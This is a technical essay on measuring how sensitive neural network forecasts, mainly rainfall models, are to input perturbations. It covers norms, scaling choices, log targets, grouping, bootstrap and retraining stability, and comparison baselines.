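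An example from the *NeuralSens* software shows how badly the signed mean can fail. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a small network on simulated data in which the output was X_1² − 0.5X_2 plus noise, and a third input, X_3, had no effect. The average slope was close to zero for both X_1 and X_3, even though X_1 had the most influence. The true slope for X_1 is 2X_1, which was negative about as often as positive, so these slopes mostly cancelled in the average. The standard deviation of the slopes was about 2 for X_1 and 0.03 for X_3, which easily separates the two inputs.

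The signed mean is still worth reporting next to the RMS response, because a norm doesn't show whether the prediction rose or fell. The two also fit together neatly:

RMS² = mean² + (standard deviation)²

The RMS for X_1 comes almost entirely from the standard deviation, so the effect of changing X_1 depends on the sample. Changing X_2 has about the same effect on every sample, because its RMS comes almost entirely from the mean.

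### Squared slopes and variance

Sensitivity analysts also average squared slopes, and have a theoretical reason to do so. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, survey results that connect this average to the total Sobol index, which is the share of the output's variance that involves a given input, either alone or in combination with others. For independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1,

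total Sobol index ≤ (mean squared slope) / (π² × variance of the output)

If the right-hand side is tiny, the input contributes little to the variance, and the analyst can ignore it. A large value doesn't show that the input matters, because the right-hand side is only an upper bound. For example, the model x_1 + 0.01 × sin(1000x_2) contains the small wiggle from the previous section. Its mean squared slope is 1 for x_1 and about 50 for x_2, yet x_2 contributes less than a thousandth of the variance. The upper bound on x_2's share is about 60, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1.

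According to *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020), rankings by mean squared slope resemble rankings by Sobol index if the model is linear or nearly so, but the two may disagree for highly nonlinear models. The example above is an extreme case of this disagreement. Ranking its inputs by the response to a reduction of 0.1 would correctly put x_1 first.

### Two things called a perturbation norm

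Ghosh and colleagues use "perturbation norm" for the size of the change in predicted rainfall, though they give no formula. Elsewhere, a norm often measures the perturbation to the *input*.

Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, searched for the change in today's weather that would most alter an AI model's forecast around a cyclone five days later. They capped the norm of that change, because an unlimited search would pick an enormous one. They tried six caps between 0.05 and 1.6 m²/s² and settled on 0.4. They then used the same kind of norm to measure how far the forecast moved, so a reader who sees "perturbation norm = 0.4" needs to know whether it refers to the change in the input or in the forecast.

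### The largest effect of a small change

The metric framework of Pizarroso and colleagues puts a norm on each side. Let the input of interest change by h_1 on the first sample, h_2 on the second, and so on up to h_N, where the changes may differ. The framework defines the model's sensitivity to that input as the largest output change per unit of input change, as the input change becomes very small:

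s = lim (ε → 0) of [largest ‖(Δ_1, …, Δ_N)‖ over all changes with ‖(h_1, …, h_N)‖ = ε] / ε

The value depends on which norms we choose. They work with the L^p family:

‖h‖_p = (|h_1|^p + … + |h_N|^p)^(1/p)

The L^p norm combines the changes in the predictions into one number. With p = 1, it is the sum of their absolute values, and with p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of their squares. As p goes to infinity, it approaches the largest absolute value, which is the L^∞ norm.

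Write g_i for the local slope at sample i. For a tiny change, Δ_i is about g_i × h_i, so the calculation becomes a budgeting problem. There is a fixed total amount of input change, and we want to divide it among the samples so that the output changes as much as possible. Their main theorem solves this for an L^p norm on the input and an L^q norm on the output. For a model with one output:

- If p ≤ q, then s is the largest |g_i|.
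- If p > q, then s = (|g_1|^α + … + |g_N|^α)^(1/α), where α = pq/(p − q).

As an example, the table shows the best way to allocate a budget of 1 across two samples with slopes of 3 and 4.

| Input norm | Output norm | Best (h_1, h_2) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | L2 | (0, 1) | 4 |
| L^∞ | L2 | (1, 1) | 5 |
| L^∞ | L1 | (1, 1) | 7 |

An L2 norm on both the input and output changes gives the steepest slope among the samples and ignores the others, even though it looks like a neutral choice. Splitting the input change between samples with different slopes lowers the result. For example, if two samples have slopes of 3 and 4, putting the whole change on the second gives 4. The split h = (0.6, 0.8) also has an L2 norm of 1, but it produces output changes of 1.8 and 3.2, whose L2 norm is only 3.67. An L^∞ norm on the input limits each sample's change separately, so every sample gets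 the full change.

### Equal steps and percentage steps

The L^∞ case matches the simplest perturbation rule, which subtracts the same amount d from every sample. To find α for it, divide the top and bottom of pq/(p − q) by p:

α = q / (1 − q/p)

As p goes to infinity, q/p vanishes and α equals q. With an L2 norm on the output, α is therefore 2, and

s = √(g_1² + … + g_N²) = √N × (root mean square of the slopes)

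We can check this without the theorem. For a small d, each response is about −d × g_i, so

RMS response ≈ d × √((g_1² + … + g_N²) / N)

A common method is to subtract a constant from the input and take the root mean square (RMS) of the resulting changes in the predictions. For small steps, this is approximately the RMS of the slopes multiplied by the step size.

A percentage reduction measures something else. If the analyst lowers every value by a fraction k, then h_i = −k × x_i, where x_i is the input's value on sample i. Each response is about −k × x_i × g_i, and

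RMS response ≈ k × √((x_1²g_1² + … + x_N²g_N²) / N)

Percentage steps weight each slope by the input's value. Suppose an input is 1 on one day, where the slope is 5, and 10 on another, where the slope is 1. With equal steps, the response on the first day is five times as large as on the second. With percentage steps, the products of slope and input are 5 and 10, so the second day gives the larger response. If the input is zero, the product is zero whatever the slope.

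In machine learning, the product of an input and its slope is called Input×Gradient. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared it with the plain slope in a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions trace two butterfly-like wings. Between the wings, two of the three variables are near zero, and a small change can send the system into either wing. The slopes for those two variables were large there, but their Input×Gradient scores were small because the inputs were small.

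Across all inputs, outputs and sampled points, the signed correlation between the slope and Input×Gradient families of methods was between −0.08 and 0.02. These values overstate the disagreement here because a norm discards the signs. With absolute values, the correlation was still low, reaching at most 0.35. Switching from subtracting a fixed amount to changing the input by a percentage can therefore change the quantity being ranked, even if the model, samples and norm stay the same.

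Higgs and colleagues point out that with standardised inputs, the reference for Input×Gradient becomes the mean instead of zero. The weights are then the distances from the mean. Multiplying standardised values by 0.9 therefore causes the same scaling problem as before, giving the most weight to unusual samples and almost none to average ones.

### α-curves

Since the norms affect the result only through α, Pizarroso and colleagues suggest calculating the sensitivity for every α instead of defending one choice. They divide out the factor that depends on N, which leaves a generalised mean of the slopes:

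M_α = ((|g_1|^α + … + |g_N|^α) / N)^(1/α)

M_α is the mean absolute slope at α = 1 and the root mean square slope at α = 2, and it approaches the largest absolute slope as α grows. Plotting M_α against α gives an α-curve for each variable. The curve never falls, and it stays flat if the slope has the same size on every sample. It climbs if a few samples are much more sensitive than the rest.

The same formula works for responses, and it gives the point where the ranking in our four-day example changes. Wind speed scores 0.1 at every α. Pressure scores 0.3 × (1/4)^(1/α), which is 0.075 at α = 1 and 0.15 at α = 2, and approaches 0.3 as α grows. Pressure ranks above wind speed only when α is greater than about 1.26, so an analyst who reports only one value of α is also choosing which input ranks first.

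Pizarroso and colleagues read a flat α-curve as evidence that the model is linear in that variable. This is reasonable for the smooth models their theorem covers, but it can fail for networks with corners. The function |x| has a slope of −1 on one side and 1 on the other, so its α-curve is flat even though the function is V-shaped. An analyst can detect this by also checking the signed mean.

### A variable with a hidden peak

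To show what an α-curve can add, they built a test from a known formula:

Y = X_1² + 2X_2 + (1/10) × ∛X_3

They drew 50,000 samples, with every input following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and added five inputs that had no effect. They calculated the slopes from the formula rather than from a trained network, so training errors couldn't affect the result.

X_3 seemed almost irrelevant when measured by the root mean square of the slopes, by permutation importance, or by SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. However, the α-curve for X_3 rose rapidly above α = 4, and its peak was far higher than the slope for X_2. The few samples with X_3 close to zero had enormous slopes, because a cube root is extremely steep near zero. The paper concludes that the usual summaries did not show a region where X_3 matters greatly.

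The arithmetic is right, but the example is less persuasive than it looks because the peak in X_3's slope, although real for infinitesimal changes, is too narrow to matter for most practical ones. The slope for X_3 exceeds X_2's slope of 2 only when X_3 is within about 0.002 of zero, which happens in roughly 86 of the 50,000 samples. A reduction of 0.1 is much wider than this region, and it changes the output through X_3 by at most 0.074, whereas the same reduction in X_2 always changes it by 0.2. For any reduction larger than about 0.022, X_3 doesn't have more effect than X_2 in any sample.

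The cube root also violates the theorem's conditions, which require continuous second derivatives, because its slope is infinite at zero. The height of the peak therefore depends on how close the nearest sample is to zero. A different set of 50,000 samples would give a different peak, and a larger data set would usually give a higher one. Even the root mean square is unstable here, because the true average of the squared slopes is infinite for this distribution.

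Their more convincing example uses real data from 442 diabetes patients. They trained a small network to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. Body-mass index ranked first at every α. Blood pressure rose from fifth at low α to second at high α, while the curve for total cholesterol barely rose. They suggest that blood pressure plays an unusually large role for some patients, and that identifying those patients could lead to a better model.

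This seems a sensible use of the method, because removing inputs based on average sensitivity alone might discard one that is crucial for a small group. But the right-hand end of an α-curve depends on a single patient, who may be in a part of the data that the network learned badly, so an analyst should look at the samples that produce the peak before drawing conclusions. A sorted list of the slopes or responses makes this easier than the curve does, since it shows which samples these are and how many there are.

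### When the prediction is a map or a set of variables

If the model predicts a map instead of a single value, each sample has a response in every grid cell, and the analyst must combine cells as well as samples. The order of the steps affects the result. Suppose reducing the input moves a band of rain, so that the forecast falls by 1 mm in the west and rises by 1 mm in the east. Averaging these changes over the map first gives a response of zero, while taking their RMS over the cells first gives 1 mm.

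Higgs and colleagues describe the same choice for slopes. They calculated a separate score for each output and then added the absolute values. Many studies instead combine the outputs into one number before calculating a score, which takes much less computation for a large model, but Higgs and colleagues found that this could miss finer structure. Combining the outputs first is fine if the question is about the combined value, such as the average rainfall over a city.

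Cells may also need different weights. On a regular grid of latitude and longitude, the cells get narrower towards the poles, and one at 60° covers about half the area of one at the equator. Weighting each squared response by the cell's area w corrects for this:

RMS response = √((w_1Δ_1² + … + w_GΔ_G²) / (w_1 + … + w_G))

where G is the number of cells. If the forecast changes by 1 mm in a cell at 60° and not at all in one at the equator, the unweighted RMS is 0.71 mm and the weighted one is 0.58 mm. Over a single city the cells are nearly the same size, so the weights make little difference.

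An L2 norm over all cells also grows with N, so a finer grid gives a larger value. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) avoids this by using a relative L2 norm, taken over all grid points and stored times, to compare a network's slopes with reference slopes from a physical model. The error is relative to the size of the reference, so the number of points largely cancels out.

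Combining different kinds of output is harder because their units don't match. If a forecast changes by 1 m/s in wind, 1 K in temperature and 100 Pa in pressure, the squares are 1, 1 and 10,000. Their sum depends almost entirely on pressure. Switching from pascals to hectopascals would make all three squares equal to 1 without changing the forecast.

Pu and colleagues solve this with energy. Their total dry energy norm converts every change into the same unit, m²/s², before adding:

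u′² + v′² + (c_p/T_r) T′² + R_a T_r (p_s′/p_r)²

Here u′ and v′ are the changes in the two wind components, T′ is the change in temperature and p_s′ the change in surface pressure. The other symbols are physical constants and reference values (270 K and 1,000 hPa). Halving this sum, integrating it over the pressure levels and the area, and dividing by the area gives the single number. With these constants, a change of 1 K counts as much as a wind change of about 1.9 m/s, and a change of 1 hPa counts as much as about 0.28 m/s.

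The "norm" has no square root, so doubling every change quadruples it. Pu and colleagues also left out humidity because AI models still handle moist processes poorly, so a perturbation that changed only the humidity forecast would score zero. That may be acceptable for studying a cyclone's track, but it would make the measure a poor choice for studying rain.

*Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) standardises the variables before adding up absolute differences, so each change is measured relative to how much its variable normally varies. The energy norm has a firmer physical basis, but standardising also works for variables without an obvious energy, such as cloud cover.

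Even after the units match, the rule for combining outputs can change how the inputs rank. The preprint about *NeuralSens* takes the plain average of the RMS slopes for the separate outputs. The published version, by Pizarroso and colleagues, instead averages the square roots of those slopes and squares the result. Suppose a model has two outputs, and the RMS slopes are 1 and 9 for input A and 4.5 and 4.5 for input B. The plain average ranks A higher, by 5 to 4.5, but the published formula ranks B higher, by 4.5 to 4, because taking square roots reduces the influence of the 9. Neither rule is wrong, but an analyst who can keep the outputs separate doesn't have to choose between them.

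### When the model predicts a logarithm

Rainfall models often predict log(1 + y) instead of the rainfall y in millimetres, because a few very wet days would otherwise dominate the training. The responses are then changes in a logarithm. If the original forecast is y and the logarithm changes by δ, the change in millimetres is

y′ − y = (1 + y)(e^δ − 1)

A small change δ in the logarithm changes the rainfall y by about (1 + y) × δ, so the same δ corresponds to very different amounts of rain at different values of y.

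| Original forecast (mm) | Change in log(1 + y) | Change in rain (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 49 | 0.02 | 1.01 |

The analyst must therefore convert both predictions to millimetres before subtracting them. Converting the norm afterwards doesn't work, because there is no single y to put into the formula. Labelling the axis of a graph of log responses "mm" is an error.

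The conversion can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the original forecasts are 0 mm for one day and 49 mm for another, and that reducing humidity mainly affects the dry day while reducing wind speed mainly affects the wet one.

| | Humidity | Wind speed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in log(1 + y) | 0.10, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.05 |
| RMS in log units | 0.071 | 0.036 |
| Changes in rain (mm) | 0.11, 0.50 | 0.01, 2.56 |
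| RMS in mm | 0.36 | 1.81 |

Humidity ranks first on the log scale, but wind speed ranks first in millimetres, by a factor of five. The ranking in millimetres is the relevant one for flooding. The log scale might suit a question about whether it will rain at all.

A log response can be read as a percentage at 49 mm, where 0.02 means about 2%, but not near zero. A percentage shouldn't depend on the unit, but near zero the change in log(1 + y) does. If a forecast rises from 0 to 1 mm, the logarithm rises by 0.69, but in tenths of a millimetre the same forecast rises from 0 to 10 and the logarithm rises by 2.40. A rise from 49 to 50 mm gives about 0.02 in either unit. The economists Chen and Roth (2022) show this problem in *Logs with zeros?* for studies that measure the effect of a treatment on outcomes such as earnings.

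Chen and Roth prove that if a treatment changes how often the outcome is zero, the average effect on this scale can be made any size by changing the unit. They reran the analyses in published economics papers that used a similar transformation. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100, as in converting dollars to cents, changed the estimated effect by more than 100% of its original value. The same arithmetic applies to a rainfall model whenever a reduction turns a dry forecast wet or a wet one dry.

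To get a percentage, they suggest dividing the average effect in ordinary units by the average outcome without the treatment. Here, that means dividing the mean response in millimetres by the mean original forecast. In the two-day example, the mean original forecast is 24.5 mm, so the reduction in humidity raises the forecast by 1.2% overall and the reduction in wind speed raises it by 5.3%.

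## When can the numbers for two variables be compared?

Response norms for temperature and pressure aren't comparable just because both are in millimetres of rain. Each norm also depends on how much the analyst changed the input, and there is no physical reason to treat a change of one kelvin as equal to a change of one pascal. The analyst has to decide which changes count as equal, and that choice can determine which variable has the larger norm.

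A linear model shows this most clearly, because its slopes are the same everywhere. Suppose it forecasts tomorrow's rain in millimetres from today's rain (mm), temperature (K) and surface pressure (Pa):

forecast = 97 + 0.5 × rain + 0.02 × temperature − 0.001 × pressure

On a day with 4 mm of rain, a temperature of 300 K and a pressure of 100,000 Pa, the forecast is 5 mm. The standard deviations of the inputs are 5 mm, 2 K and 300 Pa. The table gives the forecast's responses, in millimetres, to three kinds of reduction in one input.

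| Reduction | Rain | Temperature | Pressure | Ranking by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the value | −0.02 | −0.06 | +1.00 | Pressure, temperature, rain |
| A tenth of a standard deviation | −0.25 | −0.004 | +0.03 | Rain, pressure, temperature |
| One unit | −0.50 | −0.02 | +0.001 | Rain, temperature, pressure |

All three rankings are correct for the same model. They differ because each uses a different step. A 1% cut lowers pressure by 1,000 Pa, which is more than three standard deviations, but lowers rain by 0.04 mm, which is less than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

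### What each rule asks

The one-unit rule gives the change in the forecast per millimetre, per kelvin or per pascal. This is useful for one variable at a time, but a comparison between variables depends on the units. If the analyst records pressure in hectopascals, its one-unit response becomes 0.1 mm and pressure ranks above temperature. In kilopascals the response is 1 mm and pressure ranks first. The comparison is sound when two inputs share a unit and a meaning, such as today's rain and yesterday's.

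Dividing each response by its step doesn't make the variables comparable. In this model, it reduces every row of the table to the same slopes, 0.5, 0.02 and −0.001, which give the one-unit ranking again. The scores of Pizarroso and colleagues are also per unit of input, so the inputs need a common scale before the scores can be used to rank variables.

The standard-deviation rule measures how far the forecast moves when an input changes by an amount typical of the data. Switching from pascals to hectopascals no longer affects the result, because the step shrinks by the same factor as the pressure values. For a linear model with independent inputs, the squared responses are proportional to the inputs' shares of the forecast's variance. Here those shares are 98.6% for rain, 1.4% for pressure and 0.03% for temperature.

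The drawback is that the ranking now depends on the data as well as the model. In a dry season when the standard deviation of rain is only 0.5 mm, a step of a tenth of that moves the forecast by 0.025 mm, and rain then ranks below pressure. The choice of spread measure also matters, because where more than three-quarters of days are dry, the interquartile range of rain is zero and a step based on it leaves the input unchanged.

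The percentage rule asks about proportional changes. Economists usually go one step further and express the output as a percentage too, which gives the elasticity:

E = (∂f/∂x_j) × x_j / f(x)

An elasticity of 2 means that raising the input by 1% raises the output by about 2%. On our example day, the elasticities are 0.4 for rain, 1.2 for temperature and −20 for pressure. Elasticities have no unit, but like percentage cuts they depend on where the scale has its zero. If the same temperature is given in Celsius (26.85 °C), its elasticity falls from 1.2 to 0.11, below that of rain. Elasticities also become very large in magnitude when the forecast is close to zero. If a smaller constant in the model brought the forecast down to 0.1 mm, the elasticity for pressure would be −1,000. Elasticities are much better suited to inputs such as prices or fertiliser, where zero means "none" and a 1% change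 is realistic, than to pressure.

An analyst could also set each step to the typical measurement error of its variable. With errors of 0.2 mm, 0.5 K and 50 Pa, the responses would be 0.1, 0.01 and 0.05 mm, and the ranking would show which instrument is most worth improving.

For a general ranking of weather variables, a fraction of each variable's standard deviation seems the best default perturbation size, provided that the paper also lists the standard deviations so that readers can convert the results. Another option is to report how far each input must move to change the forecast by 0.1 mm. In the linear model, these changes are 0.2 mm of rain, 5 K and 100 Pa, and readers can judge which of them is large.

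### Variables that come in pieces

Even with a fair step, the numbers for two variables can't be compared directly if one enters the model as a single number and the other as many. Suppose a second version of the model receives rain from ten grid cells, each with a slope of 0.05, and all ten cells always have the same rain. It makes the same forecasts as the first version. But lowering the rain in one cell by a tenth of a standard deviation moves the forecast by only 0.025 mm, less than the 0.03 mm for pressure, so the change in encoding alone moves rain out of first place. Splitting a variable into lagged values from several days lowers its score in the same way.

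The remedy is a grouped perturbation, which changes all the pieces in one run. Scholbeck and colleagues extend the forward marginal effect to any set S of inputs:

Δ_S = f(x_S + h_S, x_−S) − f(x)

Here x_S holds the inputs in the group, h_S their changes, and x_−S all the other inputs. Lowering all ten cells by 0.5 mm changes the forecast by 0.25 mm, and rain again ranks first.

Adding up the separate scores works for the ten cells, but it fails when the slopes have opposite signs. A model might depend on how much pressure has changed since yesterday, with a slope of −0.001 mm per Pa for today's value and 0.001 mm per Pa for yesterday's. Lowering either value alone by 30 Pa changes the output by 0.03 mm, but lowering both by 30 Pa leaves it unchanged because the two effects cancel. An analyst who tested only the group would miss that the model uses pressure, so it helps to report the separate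 scores too.

The step must also suit the group. When the ten cells always agree, lowering each by 0.5 mm lowers their average by a tenth of its standard deviation. If the cells were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 mm, and the same step would be almost a third of that. To compare the group with a single-number variable such as pressure, the analyst should therefore base the step on the standard deviation of the group's average.

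In practice, groups can differ greatly in size. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* examines FogNet, a network that forecasts fog at a Texas airport 24 hours ahead. FogNet takes in 384 maps, which its developers sort into five groups of physically related variables. The wind group has 108 maps and the sea-surface temperature group has 12. Comparing these two groups' scores makes sense for finding out which kind of information the network depends on more, but not which kind of map matters more on average.

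The paper scored FogNet's inputs by group, by single map and by patches within each map, and warns that different groupings can lead to opposite conclusions about which inputs are influential. It treats each grouping as a separate question about the model, which seems right. A low score for one map shows only that changing that map alone has little effect. Someone who tries several groupings can pick the one that ranks a favourite variable highest. Choosing the groups before seeing any scores avoids this.

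### Different models and different targets

Comparing norms between two models requires more conditions to match. The norms should be RMS responses rather than L2 norms, and the outputs must be in the same unit. The steps must also be the same physical amount. Subtracting 0.1 from the scaled rain in both models doesn't ensure this if each model has its own scaler. The same checks apply when comparing norms for one model tested in two cities.

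When the targets differ, the responses need rescaling too. Suppose the same reduction in humidity changes one model's rainfall forecast by 0.5 mm and another model's temperature forecast by 0.2 K. Dividing each change by the standard deviation of its target, say 10 mm for rainfall and 2 K for temperature, gives 0.05 and 0.10. Relative to how much each target normally varies, the temperature forecast is twice as sensitive.

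The analyst can divide the responses by the standard deviation of either the observations or the forecasts, and the choice can change the result. Suppose network B makes the same forecasts as network A, except that they vary only half as far from the average, so all of B's responses are half as large. Dividing by the standard deviation of the observations preserves this difference, which is useful for studying how far the forecasts move. Dividing by the standard deviation of each network's own forecasts removes it, which is better for studying what drives the variation in those forecasts.

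Some analysts instead divide each norm by the total for all variables. In the linear model, a reduction of a tenth of a standard deviation gives shares of 88% for rain, 11% for pressure and 1% for temperature. Shares are easy to read, but they don't show whether the model is sensitive to anything, and adding another influential variable lowers the shares of all the others.

### Would other test days give the same ranking?

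A response norm comes from a limited set of samples, and a few unusual days can decide the order. The analyst can check this with a bootstrap:

1. Store the response of every variable on every day.
2. Draw N days at random with replacement, so that some days appear several times and others not at all.
3. Recalculate every variable's norm on those days and rank the variables.
4. Repeat this a thousand times and count how often each variable takes each rank.

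The bootstrap needs no further model runs. Each draw must use the same days for all variables. Otherwise, a variable could move up just because its draw had more stormy days.

In the previous section's four-day example, pressure had a higher RMS response than wind speed, but only because of one day. Four random draws with replacement miss that day with probability (3/4)⁴, or 32%, and wind speed then ranks first. Pressure ranks first in the other 68% of cases, so the conclusion that pressure matters more is only weakly supported.

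Weather data need one change to this procedure. Neighbouring days have similar weather, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated days, and drawing them one by one makes the results look too certain. If the correlation between one day and the next is ρ and fades steadily after that, N days are worth about

N × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent days when estimating an average. With ρ = 0.6, 400 days are worth only 100, and the true uncertainty is twice what the simple bootstrap suggests. A block bootstrap reduces this problem by drawing runs of consecutive days. The blocks should be longer than the correlation lasts. They should also be longer than the model's input window, because if each sample covers seven days and the window moves forward one day at a time, neighbouring samples share six of them. Drawing whole rainy seasons is safer still if the record has enough of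 them.

The top of a ranking can be especially unstable. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a study of language models, estimated weights for 75 features from different samples of 2,000 prompts. Between samples, 77–80% of the weights kept the same sign, but the top-five lists shared only two to four features (a Jaccard similarity of 0.25 to 0.67). These were regression weights rather than response norms, but rankings of response norms can be unstable in the same way when the scores are close.

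### Would a retrained network give the same ranking?

Resampling the days leaves the network unchanged. Training usually starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, so a second run on the same data produces a different network, often with nearly the same accuracy. Two equally good models can depend on different inputs. Statisticians call the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect.

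Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured where these differences come from. They trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular datasets and two image datasets. In one pool only the initial weights varied, in another only the order of the data, in a third only the dropout (random switching-off of units during training), and in a fourth all three. They then took pairs of networks that had similar accuracy and gave the same answer for the same input, and compared which parts of that input each network relied on most. They used four scoring methods, including the local slope and a test that covers up parts of the input.

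On the tabular data, the lists of most important inputs generally differed most between networks with different initial weights, and varying everything at once gave much the same result. The lists were more alike when only the data order or the dropout changed. Redrawing the initial weights is therefore a better test of how much a ranking could vary, since changing only the other two would make it look too stable. On images, the effects of the three sources differed less. Even the predictions varied between networks of similar accuracy. For up to about half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at least two such networks gave different predictions.

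Their comparison was a stricter test than ranking weather variables requires, because they compared the scores for one input sample at a time. Averaging over many samples should remove some of the disagreement. They also tested classification, not forecasting.

In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (2025), Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues studied a case closer to weather models. They trained 360 networks on artificial maps of sea-surface temperature with 460 ocean cells, using nine strengths of correlation between the cells, four training set sizes from 1,000 to a million maps, and ten random seeds for each combination. As the correlation grew, agreement between the networks about which cells mattered became much more variable, even though their accuracy was high. Training on a million maps largely removed the problem, but few weather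 records are that long.

When Krell and colleagues scored 2 × 2 squares instead of single cells, the agreement rose substantially, so part of the disagreement was only about which of several neighbouring cells a network used. Grouping therefore makes a ranking more stable as well as fairer. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also ranked groups of pixels. It divided images into a 16 × 16 grid, ranked the regions by their contribution and compared the rankings of different networks. The correlations between the rankings stayed stable when the networks were retrained with new seeds.

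A score that is stable across seeds can still vary with the choice of test samples. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared image networks with recordings of human brain activity, using five seeds for each training method. In one brain region, the scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.002 across seeds. But given the uncertainty from the choice of test images, the difference between a trained and an untrained network could have been anywhere from −0.014 to 0.004. Agreement across seeds alone would have given false confidence there, so it's best to report the uncertainty from seeds and from samples separately.

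This invented example gives the RMS responses, in millimetres, of five rainfall networks trained with different seeds.

| Network | Humidity | Wind speed | Cloud cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Humidity has the highest average, 0.294 mm against 0.280 mm for wind speed, but it ranks first in only three of the five networks. Cloud cover ranks last in all five. This evidence supports ranking cloud cover last and treating humidity and wind speed as tied. When there are more variables, Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation across networks or how often each input ranks among the top few.

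This retraining is unnecessary if the question concerns one particular network, such as the one a forecasting office runs, but it matters when someone uses the ranking to say which variables are informative about rain.

### Comparison with a harmless change

Even a stable response may not be specific to the variable, because any input change of that size might alter the model's output as much. Researchers testing language models have recently found that this can undermine conclusions that seemed obvious.

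Counterfactual prompting closely resembles input perturbation. Researchers edit one fact in a text, such as a patient's gender, and see whether a language model's answer changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out that every such edit also changes the wording, which language models react to. So as a baseline for each targeted edit, they had another model paraphrase the text, keeping its meaning but changing about the same fraction of the tokens (the word pieces a language model reads).

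The first test used 919 medical questions in which gender shouldn't affect the diagnosis. Swapping the patient's gender changed a smaller model's answer 14.9% of the time, and harmless paraphrases changed it 14.1% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase rate for comparison, the 14.9% would look like a serious bias. For a larger model the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but significant difference.

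They then repeated an earlier study of medical triage with 100 patient descriptions. Four kinds of edit, three questions, two models and five ways of measuring the change gave 120 tests. The edit had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases in only five of these tests, after a correction for the number of tests. All five involved the smaller model and an edit that added colourful language, and none involved gender.

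Matching the size of the edits is essential when comparing the numbers for two variables. Paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed answers to one triage question 6% of the time, while paraphrasing 60% changed them 14% of the time. Many more of the changes in writing style looked significant against a weaker baseline, which added a single irrelevant sentence at the start, probably because the style changes altered far more of the text than the added sentence did.

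A strict baseline might hide real effects, so the researchers also tested one change that should affect the answer and one that should not. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the answer changed 87% of the time in one model and 96% in the other, far above the baseline. Making the patient a year older barely affected the answer. They also applied the method to 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and found a small, consistent bias. Changing the person to a woman made "professor" slightly less likely.

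The triage result still needs some caution. The tests used only 100 descriptions and a strict threshold, so they could easily have missed modest effects, and a paraphrase that accidentally changed the meaning would have raised the baseline. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that finding an effect indistinguishable from a paraphrase's is weaker than finding no effect. The comparison on 919 questions is more convincing.

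The paraphrase baseline was tested only on text, and a humidity of 0.7 has no paraphrase. A fixed network's response to a reduction in humidity is also real, however small, but a baseline still helps show whether the network is *especially* sensitive to humidity. There are at least three ways to build one.

The closest equivalent to a paraphrase is a second, equally good measurement of the same weather. The analyst could replace the inputs with values from another weather data set for the same days, or add noise the size of the instruments' errors. This harmless change should be the same size as the targeted one. To measure the size of each, the analyst can express every input's change in standard deviations and take the square root of the sum of their squares, then scale the harmless change until the two sizes match. If lowering humidity moves the forecast by 0.20 mm and harmless changes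 of the same size move it by 0.18 mm, there is little reason to single out humidity.

A simpler baseline moves all the inputs in a random direction by the same total amount. For a linear model with p inputs, the RMS response over many random directions is

√((Δ_1² + … + Δ_p²) / p)

where Δ_1 to Δ_p are now the responses to lowering each input on its own. In the rainfall model, with steps of a tenth of a standard deviation, this gives 0.145 mm. Rain, at 0.25 mm, is well above it, while pressure and temperature are far below. These random changes aren't harmless, because they describe different weather, so the baseline shows only whether a variable matters more than a typical direction of change.

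The third option is to train the network with an extra input that can't improve its predictions, such as humidity from another year with the seasonal cycle removed. This series has a realistic spread and persists from day to day, but it holds no useful information about this year's rain. The network will usually respond to it a little anyway, as the small network in the *NeuralSens* example did to its irrelevant input. Repeating the training with several such series shows how large a response can arise from fitting noise, and a real variable shouldn't be ranked if the network's response to it is no larger than that.

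## What goes wrong when the other inputs are held fixed?

Holding the other inputs fixed is harmless when the inputs vary independently. When they are correlated, changing one alone can create a combination that never occurs, and the training data may offer little support for the model's prediction there. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that takes both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status among the samples means testing the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

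An input like this, absent from the training data or very rare in it, is off-distribution. Most cases are harder to spot. Suppose a model takes the temperature at two neighbouring weather stations. Both average 20 °C with a standard deviation s of 5 °C, and their correlation ρ is 0.99. If the temperatures follow a normal distribution, the spread of one reading when we already know the other is

s × √(1 − ρ²) = 5 × √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.7 °C

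On a day when both stations read 20 °C, we lower the first reading by half a standard deviation, to 17.5 °C. That temperature is ordinary for the first station, but the 2.5 °C gap between the stations is about 3.5 times the expected spread. Checking each input's range separately would not detect this unusual gap.

| Correlation | Spread of one input given the other | Step of 0.5, in those spreads | Step of 0.1, in those spreads |
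|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

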